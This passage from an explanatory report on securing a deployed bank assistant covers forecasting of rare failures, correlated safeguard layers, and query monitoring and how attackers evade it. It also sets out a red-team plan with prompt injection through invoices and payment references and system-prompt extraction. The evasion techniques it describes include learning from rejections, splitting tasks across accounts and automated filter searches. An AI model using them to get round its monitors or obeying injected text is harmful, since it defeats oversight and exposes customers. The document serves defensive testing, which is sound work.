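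The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had achieved 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the other. A red team that compares attacks after a single attempt may therefore dismiss the one that a patient attacker would choose.

Kazdan and colleagues recommend using more of the test's attempts on goals that no attempt has yet achieved, since extra attempts at easy goals give almost no information about the tail. They had only 10,000 recorded attempts for each goal, so they could not check forecasts that depend on a *p* below about 1 in 10,000.

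### Rare failures among many requests

The developer of a popular model may test it on 1,000 requests, while users send billions, and one of those may be far more dangerous than anything in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability, however small, that each test request would produce a harmful answer, and studied how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

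The forecast comes from a straight line fitted to the ten highest probabilities, after a transformation that makes the negative logarithm of the highest probability follow a power law in the number of requests. Suppose this negative logarithm halves whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. If the worst of 1,000 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the forecast is 1 in 100 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1 in 10 for the worst of 100,000. Testers can therefore forecast a serious problem even from a test in which nothing went wrong.

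Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. For requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes of test and deployment they tried, the figure was 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% allows a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted the whole distribution.

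In most of these experiments, "harmful answer" meant one particular sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that Jones and colleagues chose this stand-in because measuring harm by generating many answers takes a lot of compute. In a smaller experiment that did generate answers, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

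More recent work tries to measure very small probabilities directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which are too small to measure feasibly by generating answers and counting. Some existing methods often find no triggering input and return an estimate of zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers and then corrects for the steering. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the model's internal state to spot half-written answers that seem likely to turn harmful, and focus more of the test on those. A bank that rents a closed model can't see that internal state, so it would have to rely on the developer for such estimates. *Training Agents to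 Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that a small test gives a better forecast of their worst failures.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the bank's red team makes 300 independent attempts to get another customer's balance, and every one fails. The true *p* could still be well above zero. If it were 1%, the team would have a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9% chance of seeing no success. With any higher *p*, a clean result would be even less likely. The test therefore rules out values above about 1% at 95% confidence. After *n* attempts without a success, the general limit is

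1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

An upper limit of 1% on the leak rate isn't very reassuring if criminals can send 10,000 invoices, because it allows for about 100 leaks. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 attempts without a leak.

The meaning of the limit also depends on how the team spread its attempts. The limit applies to a single goal if the team made all 300 attempts at that goal, but only to the average across goals if it made one attempt at each of 300. An average of 1% could mean that attempts always succeed at 1% of the goals and never at the rest, or that they succeed 1% of the time at every goal. After 1,000 attempts at each goal, an attacker would have achieved 1% of the goals in the first case and nearly all of them in the second.

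The limit also applies only to the kinds of attempts the team made, so it means little if all 300 were rewordings of a single technique.

### Layers that fail together

If a system has *n* independent layers of defence, each of which fails against a given attack with probability *p*, all of them fail together with probability *p*ⁿ. Lohn gives the chance of at least one breach in *N* independent attacks as

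1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

By this formula, if each layer fails 10% of the time, adding one layer offsets a tenfold increase in attacks. This depends on the layers failing independently. The table adds a small chance that something defeats every layer at once, such as text in a language that none of the filters handles well.

| Layers, each failing 10% of the time | All fail on one attack | At least one breach in 1,000 attacks |
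|---|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.1% | 63% |
| Four, independent | 0.01% | 10% |
| Three, plus a 1% chance of common failure | 1.1% | Over 99.9% |
| Four, plus a 1% chance of common failure | 1.01% | Over 99.9% |

With a common failure of 1%, the fourth layer makes almost no difference.

For two layers with failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact chance that both fail on the same input:

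*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured such correlations using 560 agent actions that safeguards should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their failures had been independent, both judges would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies brought no clear advantage.

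Pairing a judge with a different kind of safeguard worked better. A set of 174 fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text of each action missed 13.4% of dangerous actions on its own. Together with one of the judges, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The pair missed only seven actions, too few for Yang to claim independence. A safeguard can also fail independently and still be weak. These rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection they weren't written for.

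A layer's score on its own is a poor guide to how much protection it adds to the other layers. When Yang extended the rules, their miss rate fell from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A second AI filter is therefore likely to add less to the bank's defences than the filter's own test results suggest. Limiting the look-up tool's permissions would complement the first filter better, since those limits don't depend on reading the attacker's text correctly.

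Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, using 100 harmful requests and an attacker who adapted to each defence. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, reduced attack success from 74% to 3%. The researchers also tested the other six without it. Individually, each let through between 65% and 75% of requests. If the six failed independently, together they would let through 14%, but they let through 57%.

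Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives far too low an estimate here because five of the six layers hardly reduced the attack's success. Their failure rates mostly reflect how often the unprotected model refuses, so multiplying them counts the same refusals repeatedly. Even a more careful estimate, the share of requests that got past each layer when it was tested separately, was too low at 47%.

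Much of the shared failure arose because some requests were easy to get answered whichever safeguard was in place. Accounting for this removed 71% of the correlation among the six weaker layers. These differences in difficulty also make the average *p* misleading. Adding the layers raised the refusal rate on 100 harmless requests from 8% for the model alone to 83% for the full stack of seven.

### Attackers who learn

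All these formulas treat *p* as fixed, but an adaptive attacker changes it. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, one filter at the same setting blocked every prompt from one attack and none of the 100 prompts from another. Even the strongest safeguard, which let through 3% under the main attack, let through 19% under a different attack with about a thirtieth of the search budget. A failure rate measured against one attacker therefore may not hold against another. The tests by Yang and by Jones and colleagues included no adaptive attacker, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who use earlier results to choose their next attempt.

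Learning also changes how layers combine. Lohn considers an attacker who tries each layer until it gives way and can then get past it every time. On average, this attacker needs

*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*

failed attempts to defeat *n* layers. With three layers that each fail 10% of the time, that is 27 failures, whereas an attacker who learns nothing needs 1,000 attempts on average to get past all three at once. With five layers, the figures are 45 and 100,000. For an attacker who learns, each new layer adds a fixed amount of work instead of multiplying it.

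This is close to the worst case for the defender, because it assumes that the attacker can tell which layer stopped an attempt and that the defender doesn't repair layers the attacker has beaten. The sender of a malicious invoice normally gets no reply and so can't learn this way, but a customer in the bank's chat window can learn something from every refusal.

Each failed attempt also gives the defender a chance to detect the attack. If the bank detects 5% of failed attempts and responds by removing the attacker and repairing the layers, an attacker who needs 27 failures gets through undetected about 25% of the time. If it detects 20%, the chance falls to about 0.24%. Even then, if attackers could start 1,000 separate campaigns, at least one would get through about 91% of the time.

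## Do secrecy and monitoring protect a deployed system?

The bank could refuse to tell anyone which model its assistant runs on, how its filters work or what its tools can do. It could also record what users send and close the accounts of people who seem to be probing for weaknesses.

### Hiding the design

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now known as *Kerckhoffs's principle*, was that a cipher must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret. An army can replace a lost key the same day, but if it relies on a secret machine, it has to replace every machine once the enemy captures one. Designers should therefore assume that the attacker knows how the system works, though they don't have to publish the design.

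The bank's look-up tool passes this test if it takes the customer's identity from the login, since an attacker who reads the tool's code still needs another customer's password. A filter fails the test if it stops working once people know which phrases it looks for. Trained models fit the principle badly because they have nothing like a key. Their weaknesses lie in a huge number of learned parameters, which the operator can't replace quickly.

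People who defend secrecy usually claim only that withholding details slows attackers down. A bank can withhold details for this reason and still design its defences for an attacker who knows everything. The danger is that the bank will count secrecy as protection and spend less on other defences.

Some evidence suggests that attackers without full instructions need more time. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated search had defeated leading filters from Anthropic and OpenAI. The search learned only whether the filter had blocked each query, but it needed hundreds of thousands of queries and drew many flags. The institute withheld some details from the public, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. However, the institute was hiding details of an attack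 rather than a defence, and the time taken may reflect the difficulty of the work more than any secrecy.

The evidence against relying on a secret design is stronger. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues attacked classifiers protected by four monitoring systems. Their attacks didn't rely on knowing which system was in place, or whether there was one, and the best attack on each system succeeded at least 99% of the time. CAISI's hijacking attacks likewise worked in simulated businesses they weren't designed for.

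Hiding the system's feedback has a clearer effect. The attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed more than 200 times as many queries when the system returned only the top label.

### Limits on answers, queries and accounts

An operator can withhold scores or make them unreliable. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, proposed a way to do the second. A classifier first computes a raw score for each category, called a *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The defence multiplies all the logits by a random positive factor *m*, which it draws afresh for every query. For any two categories *i* and *j*, the ratio of the probabilities becomes

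*p*ᵢ′ / *p*ⱼ′ = (*p*ᵢ / *p*ⱼ)ᵐ

The top category stays the same, so the classifier is as accurate as before. For the file that scores 0.62 for payslip, 0.30 for invoice and 0.08 for everything else, the returned scores are 0.49, 0.34 and 0.17 with *m* = 0.5, and 0.97, 0.03 and almost zero with *m* = 5. An attacker whose small change raised the true invoice score from 0.30 to 0.33 could easily miss that increase among these much larger variations.

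In the tests, the attacker knew how the defence worked, but not the current value of *m*. The attacker could send up to 10,000 queries and could send the same query more than once. The table shows how often four score-guided attacks succeeded against one classifier of small photographs.

| Attack | No defence | *m* between 0.5 and 10 | *m* between 0.5 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES (sampled directions) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 73.0% |
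| Square Attack (random search) | 100% | 59.9% | 43.1% |
| Bandit (reuses earlier estimates) | 100% | 25.7% | 1.6% |
| SignHunter (up or down only) | 100% | 18.8% | 17.9% |

A real attacker would choose the attack that works best, so the 73.0% matters more to a defender than the 1.6%. When NES succeeded against the wider range, it took about 1,400 queries on average, well within the budget. An attacker can also send each query many times and average the answers, which cancels much of the randomness. With 25 to 100 repeats, Square Attack succeeded 62% to 76% of the time.

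Dashtbani and colleagues tried only one adaptive attack, averaging, on their own defence. Their work on a rival defence, which distorts scores in a fixed pattern, suggests that other adaptive attacks might do better. Square Attack succeeded 45.8% of the time against the rival defence, and 81.4% of the time once they adapted the attack to the pattern.

Random scaling doesn't change the label, so it doesn't stop label-only attacks. Dashtbani and colleagues say these attacks need thousands of queries rather than dozens, but in tests by Feng and colleagues, one that accepted any wrong label averaged about 150 queries per success on small images, even with monitoring in place. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) address label-only attacks with a system that picks a few small models at random to answer each query,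 which makes the boundary between categories harder to locate. They warn that careless use of randomness makes the answers less accurate for honest users.

Random scaling also makes the scores less useful. In one test, the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy rose from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%. The bank can avoid this problem by showing scores only to staff, so the defence better suits a company whose customers want scores but don't rely on their exact values.

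A rate limit slows an attacker's search. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image service once allowed, a single account could send 660,000 queries in about six hours. At 100 an hour, it would need 275 days, and few bank customers would notice the limit. But an attacker with 100 accounts would need less than three days, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open accounts.

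Identity checks make accounts more expensive, and bans force the attacker to keep buying new ones. The bank already verifies its customers, but it can't require proof of identity from every visitor to its public website. Attackers can also use other people's accounts, as the political hacker did with stolen API keys. A ban then cuts off the account's owner, and the attacker switches to another stolen key.

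### Looking for runs of similar queries

Someone searching for an adversarial image sends many nearly identical queries, and someone probing a chat filter gets one refusal after another. A filter that judges each query separately can't detect either pattern. Researchers call a defence *stateful* if it uses a record of earlier queries to judge new ones.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first such system for adversarial images. It turns each image into a short list of numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar lists. It then measures the average distance between each new query and the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account. If that distance is too small, the operator closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would raise an alarm.

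Existing attacks on Chen and colleagues' monitoring system triggered hundreds or thousands of alarms for each adversarial image. The researchers' own best attempt to evade it still triggered 97, and because each alarm closes an account, an attacker would have needed about 97 accounts. The system depended partly on keeping its similarity measure secret. Chen and colleagues argued that an attacker would need thousands of accounts to work out the measure, because each closed account would reveal so little.

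Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed in *Blacklight* that attackers could get many accounts, so their system compares each query with recent queries from all users and rejects it if it is too similar to any of them. The system stores fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from parts of each image, rather than the images themselves. Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries, and no attack succeeded when it rejected every query it detected.

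Both teams had tested attackers who knew about the defence and tried to get round it, but Feng and colleagues designed better attacks. In their tests, Blacklight again stopped every standard attack, but the best new attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on each of three image collections. The extra queries would have cost from under $1 to about $18 per image at typical commercial prices. Against the system that bans accounts, ordinary attacks now needed only 2 to 21 accounts, partly because researchers had developed more efficient attacks since 2019. A developer's claim to have tested adaptive attacks therefore covers only the attacks the developer thought of.

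The new attacks worked because an attacker can also learn from rejections. The attacker needs to know only which queries the system rejects, not how it measures similarity. Chen and colleagues had suggested delaying each ban so that the attacker couldn't tell which query caused it. Feng and colleagues considered replacing rejections with random answers, but think an attacker could learn to recognise the random answers.

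### False alarms

Feng and colleagues made the Blacklight monitor stricter, but every new attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The share of ordinary images it wrongly flagged rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. If the bank received 10,000 uploads a day, its false alarms would rise from 20 a day to 90.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved upper limits on how many attack queries such a monitor can catch at a given false-alarm rate, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. In their tests of two systems, catching more attacks always meant more false alarms. The trade-off got worse as the attacker's queries became less alike, because the monitor then had to treat less similar images as suspicious.

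The bank's false-alarm rate could be much higher than the rate for random photographs, since honest customers also send similar files. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. A customer's payslips for March and April may differ only in a few figures, and their colleagues' payslips use the same form. The bank would have to measure false alarms on its own uploads, and closing accounts automatically would be foolish. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) proposes looking at a query's whole history instead of comparing it with one earlier query at a time, partly to avoid false alarms from such similarities.

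### Monitoring batches of traffic

The AI Security Institute's search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's filter and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The institute ran the OpenAI test from accounts exempt from bans, and says repeated flags would probably have got standard accounts banned. The finding shows that a leading filter can fail when nobody acts on its warnings, but an ordinary customer would face more obstacles.

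The institute recommends *batch-level monitoring*, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. An operator can count the flags on each account, compare accounts with one another, or check whether the whole stream of requests has changed. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* takes the last approach, testing statistically whether a batch of incoming prompts comes from the same distribution as normal traffic. Detection is difficult because harmless requests heavily dilute the attack.

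Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day, and an attacker spreads 660,000 queries over ten days. The attack makes up less than 0.07% of the traffic but stands out more among the flagged requests. If the filter flags 0.1% of ordinary requests and half of the attacker's, the daily number of flags rises from about 100,000 to 133,000. If all the attack queries come from one account, that account collects 33,000 flags a day, which the provider can notice without statistical analysis.

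Staff can't investigate every flag, however. Operators can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small share of harmless traffic, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitors by how many attacks they catch at a fixed false-alarm rate. Operators can also use past traffic to improve the filter itself. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used ten months of real conversations to test a jailbreak detector that was retrained every week on its own labels. Retraining reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms held at 0.1%. This works because jailbreaks in general use change slowly, and an attacker who invents a new one may be harder to predict.

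Grouping similar queries isn't a complete defence either. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) explains how a record of earlier queries can help block a request that would otherwise get through, but its title indicates that monitors based on such groups won't stop a persistent search. Attackers can also split a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that reasoned over many separate conversations and found that split-up tasks still often got past it.

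### Attackers with many accounts

An attacker who spreads queries over many accounts makes each account look less suspicious. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested whether a monitor could still detect people copying a model. When the monitor examined 100 accounts together, it caught 94% of campaigns that used 5,000 prompts to copy one narrow ability. It caught broader campaigns only when they made up almost all the traffic. The test conditions favoured the defender, because the campaigns accounted for 46% to 94% of the queries examined, far more than any copier's share of the traffic on a popular service.

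Pooling queries from all accounts by topic was better at ranking disguised campaigns as suspicious, but it raised false alarms in 12% to 28% of ordinary weeks, depending on the version, or about 6 to 15 a year. Each false alarm could start an investigation into innocent customers.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such trouble. It considers an attacker who splits a task among identities that the operator can't link with certainty, and an operator who will wrongly block only a small, fixed share of honest requests. As the number of retries grows, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100%, even against the best policy in the class the paper studies. The result concerns unlimited retries, so identity checks and rate limits still help by making each retry slower or more expensive.

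### What monitoring costs in privacy

A monitor has to store people's queries, and storing them for longer gives more protection. Chen and colleagues imagined an attacker with one account who always knows when the next query would raise an alarm and waits for the stored queries to expire. If the operator keeps queries for 100 hours, an attack that would otherwise raise 97 alarms takes more than a year. Keeping them for 50 hours halves that time. Against the later attacks, which needed at most 21 accounts, 100 hours of storage would delay the attacker by less than three months.

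The bank's uploads contain names, salaries and addresses, so a store of them would be worth stealing. Fingerprints reduce this risk because they don't contain the picture, though they show which uploads resemble each other. Linking accounts is more intrusive, since the operator has to compare customers' timing, network routes and topics, including those of customers who have never triggered an alarm. The bank could limit the intrusion by keeping fingerprints for only a few days and having a person look at the underlying files only after repeated alarms.

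Some attacks don't produce a series of queries that monitoring could detect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect an adversarial image that the attacker prepared entirely on a surrogate model. The sender of a malicious invoice may also need only one document and one customer to upload it. In such cases, keeping a longer record or setting a stricter threshold wouldn't help the bank.

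## How can an organisation assess its exposure before deployment?

Monitoring can't stop an attack that needs only one invoice, so the bank has to look for weaknesses before customers start using the assistant. The bank can't try every attack, so much of the work is deciding what to test and what will count as a failure.

### What the published guidance covers

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that works on software security, published a full procedure in October 2026. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides an assessment into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July, when the draft was open for comment. The table's second column follows that description, and the third applies it to the bank.

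| Phase | What it should produce | For the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | Objectives, a team, rules of engagement | A signed scope and a list of harms |
| 2. Reconnaissance | What an outsider can learn about the design and defences | Whether the chat window reveals which model it uses |
| 3. Attack surface mapping | A map of entry points, data flows and guardrails, turned into a test plan | The inventory and test plan below |
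| 4. Exploitation | Working attacks, grouped by the harm they cause | Successful injections and leaks, with full records |
| 5. Persistence | Evidence of whether an attack outlasts the conversation or gains new powers | Whether text in one invoice affects a later chat |
| 6. Impact assessment | The data exposed, how far the damage spreads, a severity rating | Findings ranked by consequence |
| 7. Reporting | Scores that others can reproduce | Success rates, with attempts and judge stated |
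| 8. Remediation | A detection rule and a repeatable test for each confirmed attack | Repairs, and a retest of each |

Other guidance starts differently. CSET begins with the threat model, because it determines which tests are in scope and which outputs count as harmful. In the OWASP manual, testers map the system and then compare the map with lists of known threats. *AI security testing*, a guide from OWASP's separate AI Exchange project, also has testers understand the system before they identify threats. Starting with a threat model keeps a small team from wasting time on attackers it doesn't worry about, but it limits the test to attackers someone has already thought of. The bank can start with the three attackers in its short threat model and add any others it finds when it maps the system.

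There is also disagreement about how much of the software to test. For the exploitation phase, NeuralTrust lists only attacks on AI, such as prompt injection and model extraction. Sinha and colleagues want one team to test the AI and the ordinary software together, while their opponents want separate reward programmes for AI flaws and separate centres for reporting them. The bank's upload feature is a reason to prefer a joint team, because a single file could carry hidden instructions for the model or exploit outdated software that opens the file before it reaches the model.

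The most important practical conflict is over repairs. Under the OWASP procedure, engineers turn each successful attack into a *regression test* and rerun it after every change. Sinha and colleagues point out that many AI flaws have no known fix. They want red teams to report a class of weakness, treat each working attack as one instance of it, and surround the model with other defences. A bank can follow both pieces of advice, as long as nobody takes a passed regression test as proof that the whole class of weakness is gone.

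NIST's current drafts each cover part of this assessment. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 on how to choose, run and report tests that use a fixed set of questions. The draft is meant for companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, and CAISI acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out four stages for designing a customised assessment of any kind of AI. According to NIST (2026), Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor to their 2025 taxonomy in November, with a focus on attacks on agents. It provides a shared vocabulary but not a test plan.

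NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on AI evaluation from an international network, excludes red-teaming and agents from its scope. A bank that followed only the guidance on benchmarks could run its tests correctly without ever checking how the assistant handles a malicious invoice.

### Listing harms and points of contact

The bank first decides what it has to lose and how bad each loss would be. It might use four levels:

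- **Level 4:** an outsider obtains a customer's financial records.
- **Level 3:** a customer loses money by acting on a false answer, or the bank has to honour a false promise.
- **Level 2:** the assistant produces offensive or dangerous content in the bank's name, or stops working for hours.
- **Level 1:** an outsider learns something about the assistant that the bank would rather keep private, such as its system prompt.

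It then lists every way an outsider could influence the assistant or get information from it. The figures in this inventory, and in the test plan and results that follow, are invented for the example.

| Item | Kind | Outsiders who can reach or influence it | Limit or permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website chat | Entry point | Anyone | 30 messages an hour |
| App chat | Entry point | Customers | 100 messages an hour |
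| Document upload | Entry point | Customers, and whoever wrote the document | 20 files a day |
| Answers | Output | Whoever is chatting | Text and links, no images from outside |
| "Blocked" notice | Output | Whoever is chatting | Doesn't name the filter |
| Document label | Output | Customers | Label only; scores go to staff |
| Help articles | Data source | Nobody | 400 articles, which 6 employees can edit |
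| Transaction history | Data source | Customers, and anyone who pays them | Last 90 days, with payment references |
| Account look-up | Tool | Customers, through the assistant | Read only; identity comes from the login |
| Conversation records | Data store | Nobody directly, but they contain outsiders' text | Kept for 30 days; 12 employees can read them |

A fourth attacker can reach the assistant through the transaction history. A payment reference is a short text written by the payer, so anyone who sends a customer a small sum can write text that the assistant will read. The original threat model omitted this attacker because it classed transactions as the bank's own data. Unlike the sender of an invoice, the payer doesn't need the customer to upload anything.

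The bank has to check that the permissions in the last column are accurate. For example, if the chat window did load images from outside addresses, a hijacked answer could send the customer's balance to whoever runs the address. That would be a level 4 harm, even with the same model and look-up tool.

### A test plan with the rules fixed in advance

The bank can now match each attacker with the items they can reach, and choose tests for the combinations that could do serious harm.

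| Test | Attacker | Goals × attempts | What counts as a success | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask the look-up tool directly for someone else's account | Anyone who has hijacked the model | 20 kinds of request × 10 = 200 | Any data from the wrong account | Program |
| 2. Get another customer's records through the chat | Customer | 10 × 300 = 3,000 | A record belonging to someone else appears | Program |
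| 3. Hide instructions in an invoice | Sender of the invoice | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | The planted false answer, or a look-up that the customer's question didn't call for | Program, then people |
| 4. Hide instructions in a payment reference | Payer | 5 × 100 = 500 | Same as test 3 | Program, then people |
| 5. Get a false promise in the bank's name | Website visitor | 50 × 10 = 500 | A clear offer of terms the bank doesn't offer | People |
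| 6. Extract the system prompt | Website visitor | 5 passages × 40 = 200 | Ten or more consecutive words match the original | Program |
| 7. Get an invoice labelled as a payslip | Customer | 100 documents × up to 1,000 queries | The label changes, and two clerks still see an invoice | Program, then people |
| 8. Ask ordinary questions | None | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | The assistant wrongly refuses | People check every refusal |

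Security testers also spend several days checking the login, the upload software, the server's settings and any exposed keys. They test whether unusually demanding inputs slow the service for other people.

The bank should write down the success rules before testing, because it's easy to reinterpret an awkward answer afterwards. In test 5, "You may qualify for a lower rate, please ask an adviser" would not count, but "We will give you 1%" would. For test 2, the bank creates fictional customers with distinctive balances. A program can then search the answers for those balances, so nobody has to guess whether the model leaked a stored figure or made one up.

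People can judge every answer in test 5. At a minute each, 500 answers take one person a little over eight hours. A second person should label about 100 of the same answers so that the bank knows how often its judges disagree. If the bank used a language model as the judge, it would still have to check the model's verdicts against human labels.

The number of attempts a test needs depends on the harm and on how often the team expects the attack to succeed. Test 2 concerns a level 4 harm and should never succeed, so it needs many attempts. Even 300 failures would rule out only success rates above about 1% for the kinds of attack tried. Test 3 will probably succeed sometimes, and 100 attempts per goal are enough for a rough estimate of how often. Those 100 attempts should cover perhaps ten techniques rather than 100 versions of one.

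A single attempt per goal would be too few. When CAISI repeated each of its five agent hijacking tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A tester who tried each task only once would also miss much of the evidence about which tasks are hard.

The team also needs time to explore, so testers can spend the first week trying whatever they like and picking the most promising techniques. They then run the planned number of attempts with documents and questions they haven't practised on, and calculate success rates only from those attempts. They still report any weaknesses they found while exploring, but without a success rate.

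### What the tools automate

CSET reviewed 23 red-teaming tools. Of these, 18 could test a system directly, and the other five only helped testers, for example by generating prompts. CSET distinguishes tools that come with a ready-made test from tools that let testers run their own. Ready-made tests are convenient, but their developers have already chosen the threat model.

garak, an open-source scanner from the chipmaker Nvidia, comes ready to use. As *garak* (2024) explains, one component connects to the target, "probes" send known attacks, "buffs" alter the prompts, and "detectors" check the replies for signs of success. It is meant for security teams with no background in machine learning. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, presents it as a first scan that a company can run on its own chatbot with hardware it already has.

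Microsoft's PyRIT can use one language model to attack the target and another to score the answers, so its attacks can respond to what the target does. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides a common way to test many kinds of AI system, but the team has to supply the test data and write code. Inspect suits tests 3 and 4 best. CAISI has published an integration of Inspect with AgentDojo, which already includes a simulated bank, so the team could start from that bank and substitute its own tools.

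The scores need as much scrutiny as the attacks. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) credits the scanner garak with very detailed reports and more than 20 attack-evaluator pairs. But it classifies garak's evaluation as string-matching, which can fail in the same way as a search for refusal phrases.

More than half of the tools in CSET's review used AI to score answers, and none had explicit infrastructure for human scoring. CSET also found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the scores were. The 2024 comparison reports that PyRIT has a method for evaluating its own scorer, but this only lets users measure the scorer's reliability and doesn't guarantee it. Whichever tool it uses, the bank should export the full record of prompts and answers, because it can't check a success rate without it.

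If garak finds nothing, the bank knows that a set of published attacks failed, according to garak's detectors, against whatever the team connected it to. If the team connected it to the rented model alone, the scan didn't test the bank's system prompt, filters or tools. A standard scan also lacks the bank's own success rules, so it can't detect a false mortgage offer. It doesn't cover the payment references, the look-up tool's permissions, the upload software, or attacks invented after garak's last update.

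A scan is still worth running early because it takes little effort. Attackers try easy methods first, and Sinha and colleagues note that cybersecurity teams do the same. The red-teaming guide from Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) follows a similar order, moving from individual prompts to attacks on the whole system. The bank should run test 1 even before the scan. It takes minutes, and if the tool reveals other people's accounts, the bank has to fix that before anything else.

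### How much access do testers need?

The bank's testers may need more access than its attackers, who are outsiders. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on outsider access alone. It distinguishes white-box access from *outside-the-box* access, which covers documents, source code, training data and the results of internal tests.

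One of their reasons is that there are far too many possible inputs to cover. Testers with only query access have to guess which inputs matter, and they can find failures but can't establish that there are none. They also can't study the system's parts separately. If the bank's assistant refuses a request, a black-box tester doesn't know whether the refusal came from the model or a filter, and so can't tell whether the model would be safe if someone got past the filter.

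White-box access also makes the search for failures more effective. Many black-box attacks slowly estimate quantities, such as gradients, that a white-box tester can calculate directly. Testers with access to the parameters can also retrain the model slightly or manipulate its internal state to look for harmful abilities that training has hidden. When they find a failure, they are more likely to locate its cause. Casper and colleagues therefore consider white-box audits more useful for finding problems, even in a system that the public will only use as a black box.

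They also concede that some black-box methods compete well with white-box ones, particularly on language models, where people have written some of the most effective attacks by hand. This weakens the case for white-box access more for chatbots than for image classifiers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit requires at least black-box testing. Such testing yields direct evidence about the specific system, works whatever the system's internal design, and reflects how the system would behave in use. It also avoids some of the risks of giving testers more access, such as a leak of the model. It suits security testing in particular because most attackers are outsiders too. CSET's suggested questions for choosing a tool include whether its access to the system resembles that of the relevant attackers.

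These positions are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. The defence of black-box access treats it as a minimum without specifying when an auditor needs more, while Casper and colleagues argue that this minimum is not enough for a rigorous audit. How much access the auditor needs depends on whether the bank wants to find a weakness or to learn how hard it is to exploit.

Testers looking for weaknesses should have all the information the bank can give them. A red team has a few weeks, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the assistant stays online. Testers who can read the system prompt, the filter settings and the tool's code don't have to spend those weeks guessing, and the bank takes little risk by sharing material it already owns.

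The team should then repeat every serious attack through the ordinary interface, using only what the attacker would know, to judge how hard each weakness is to exploit. If an attack fails under these conditions, the team should lower the finding's priority but keep it on the list, because details about the model can leak and a real attacker may be more patient than the testers. The report should state what access the testers had for each result. Casper and colleagues also call for this, since readers need it to interpret an audit properly.

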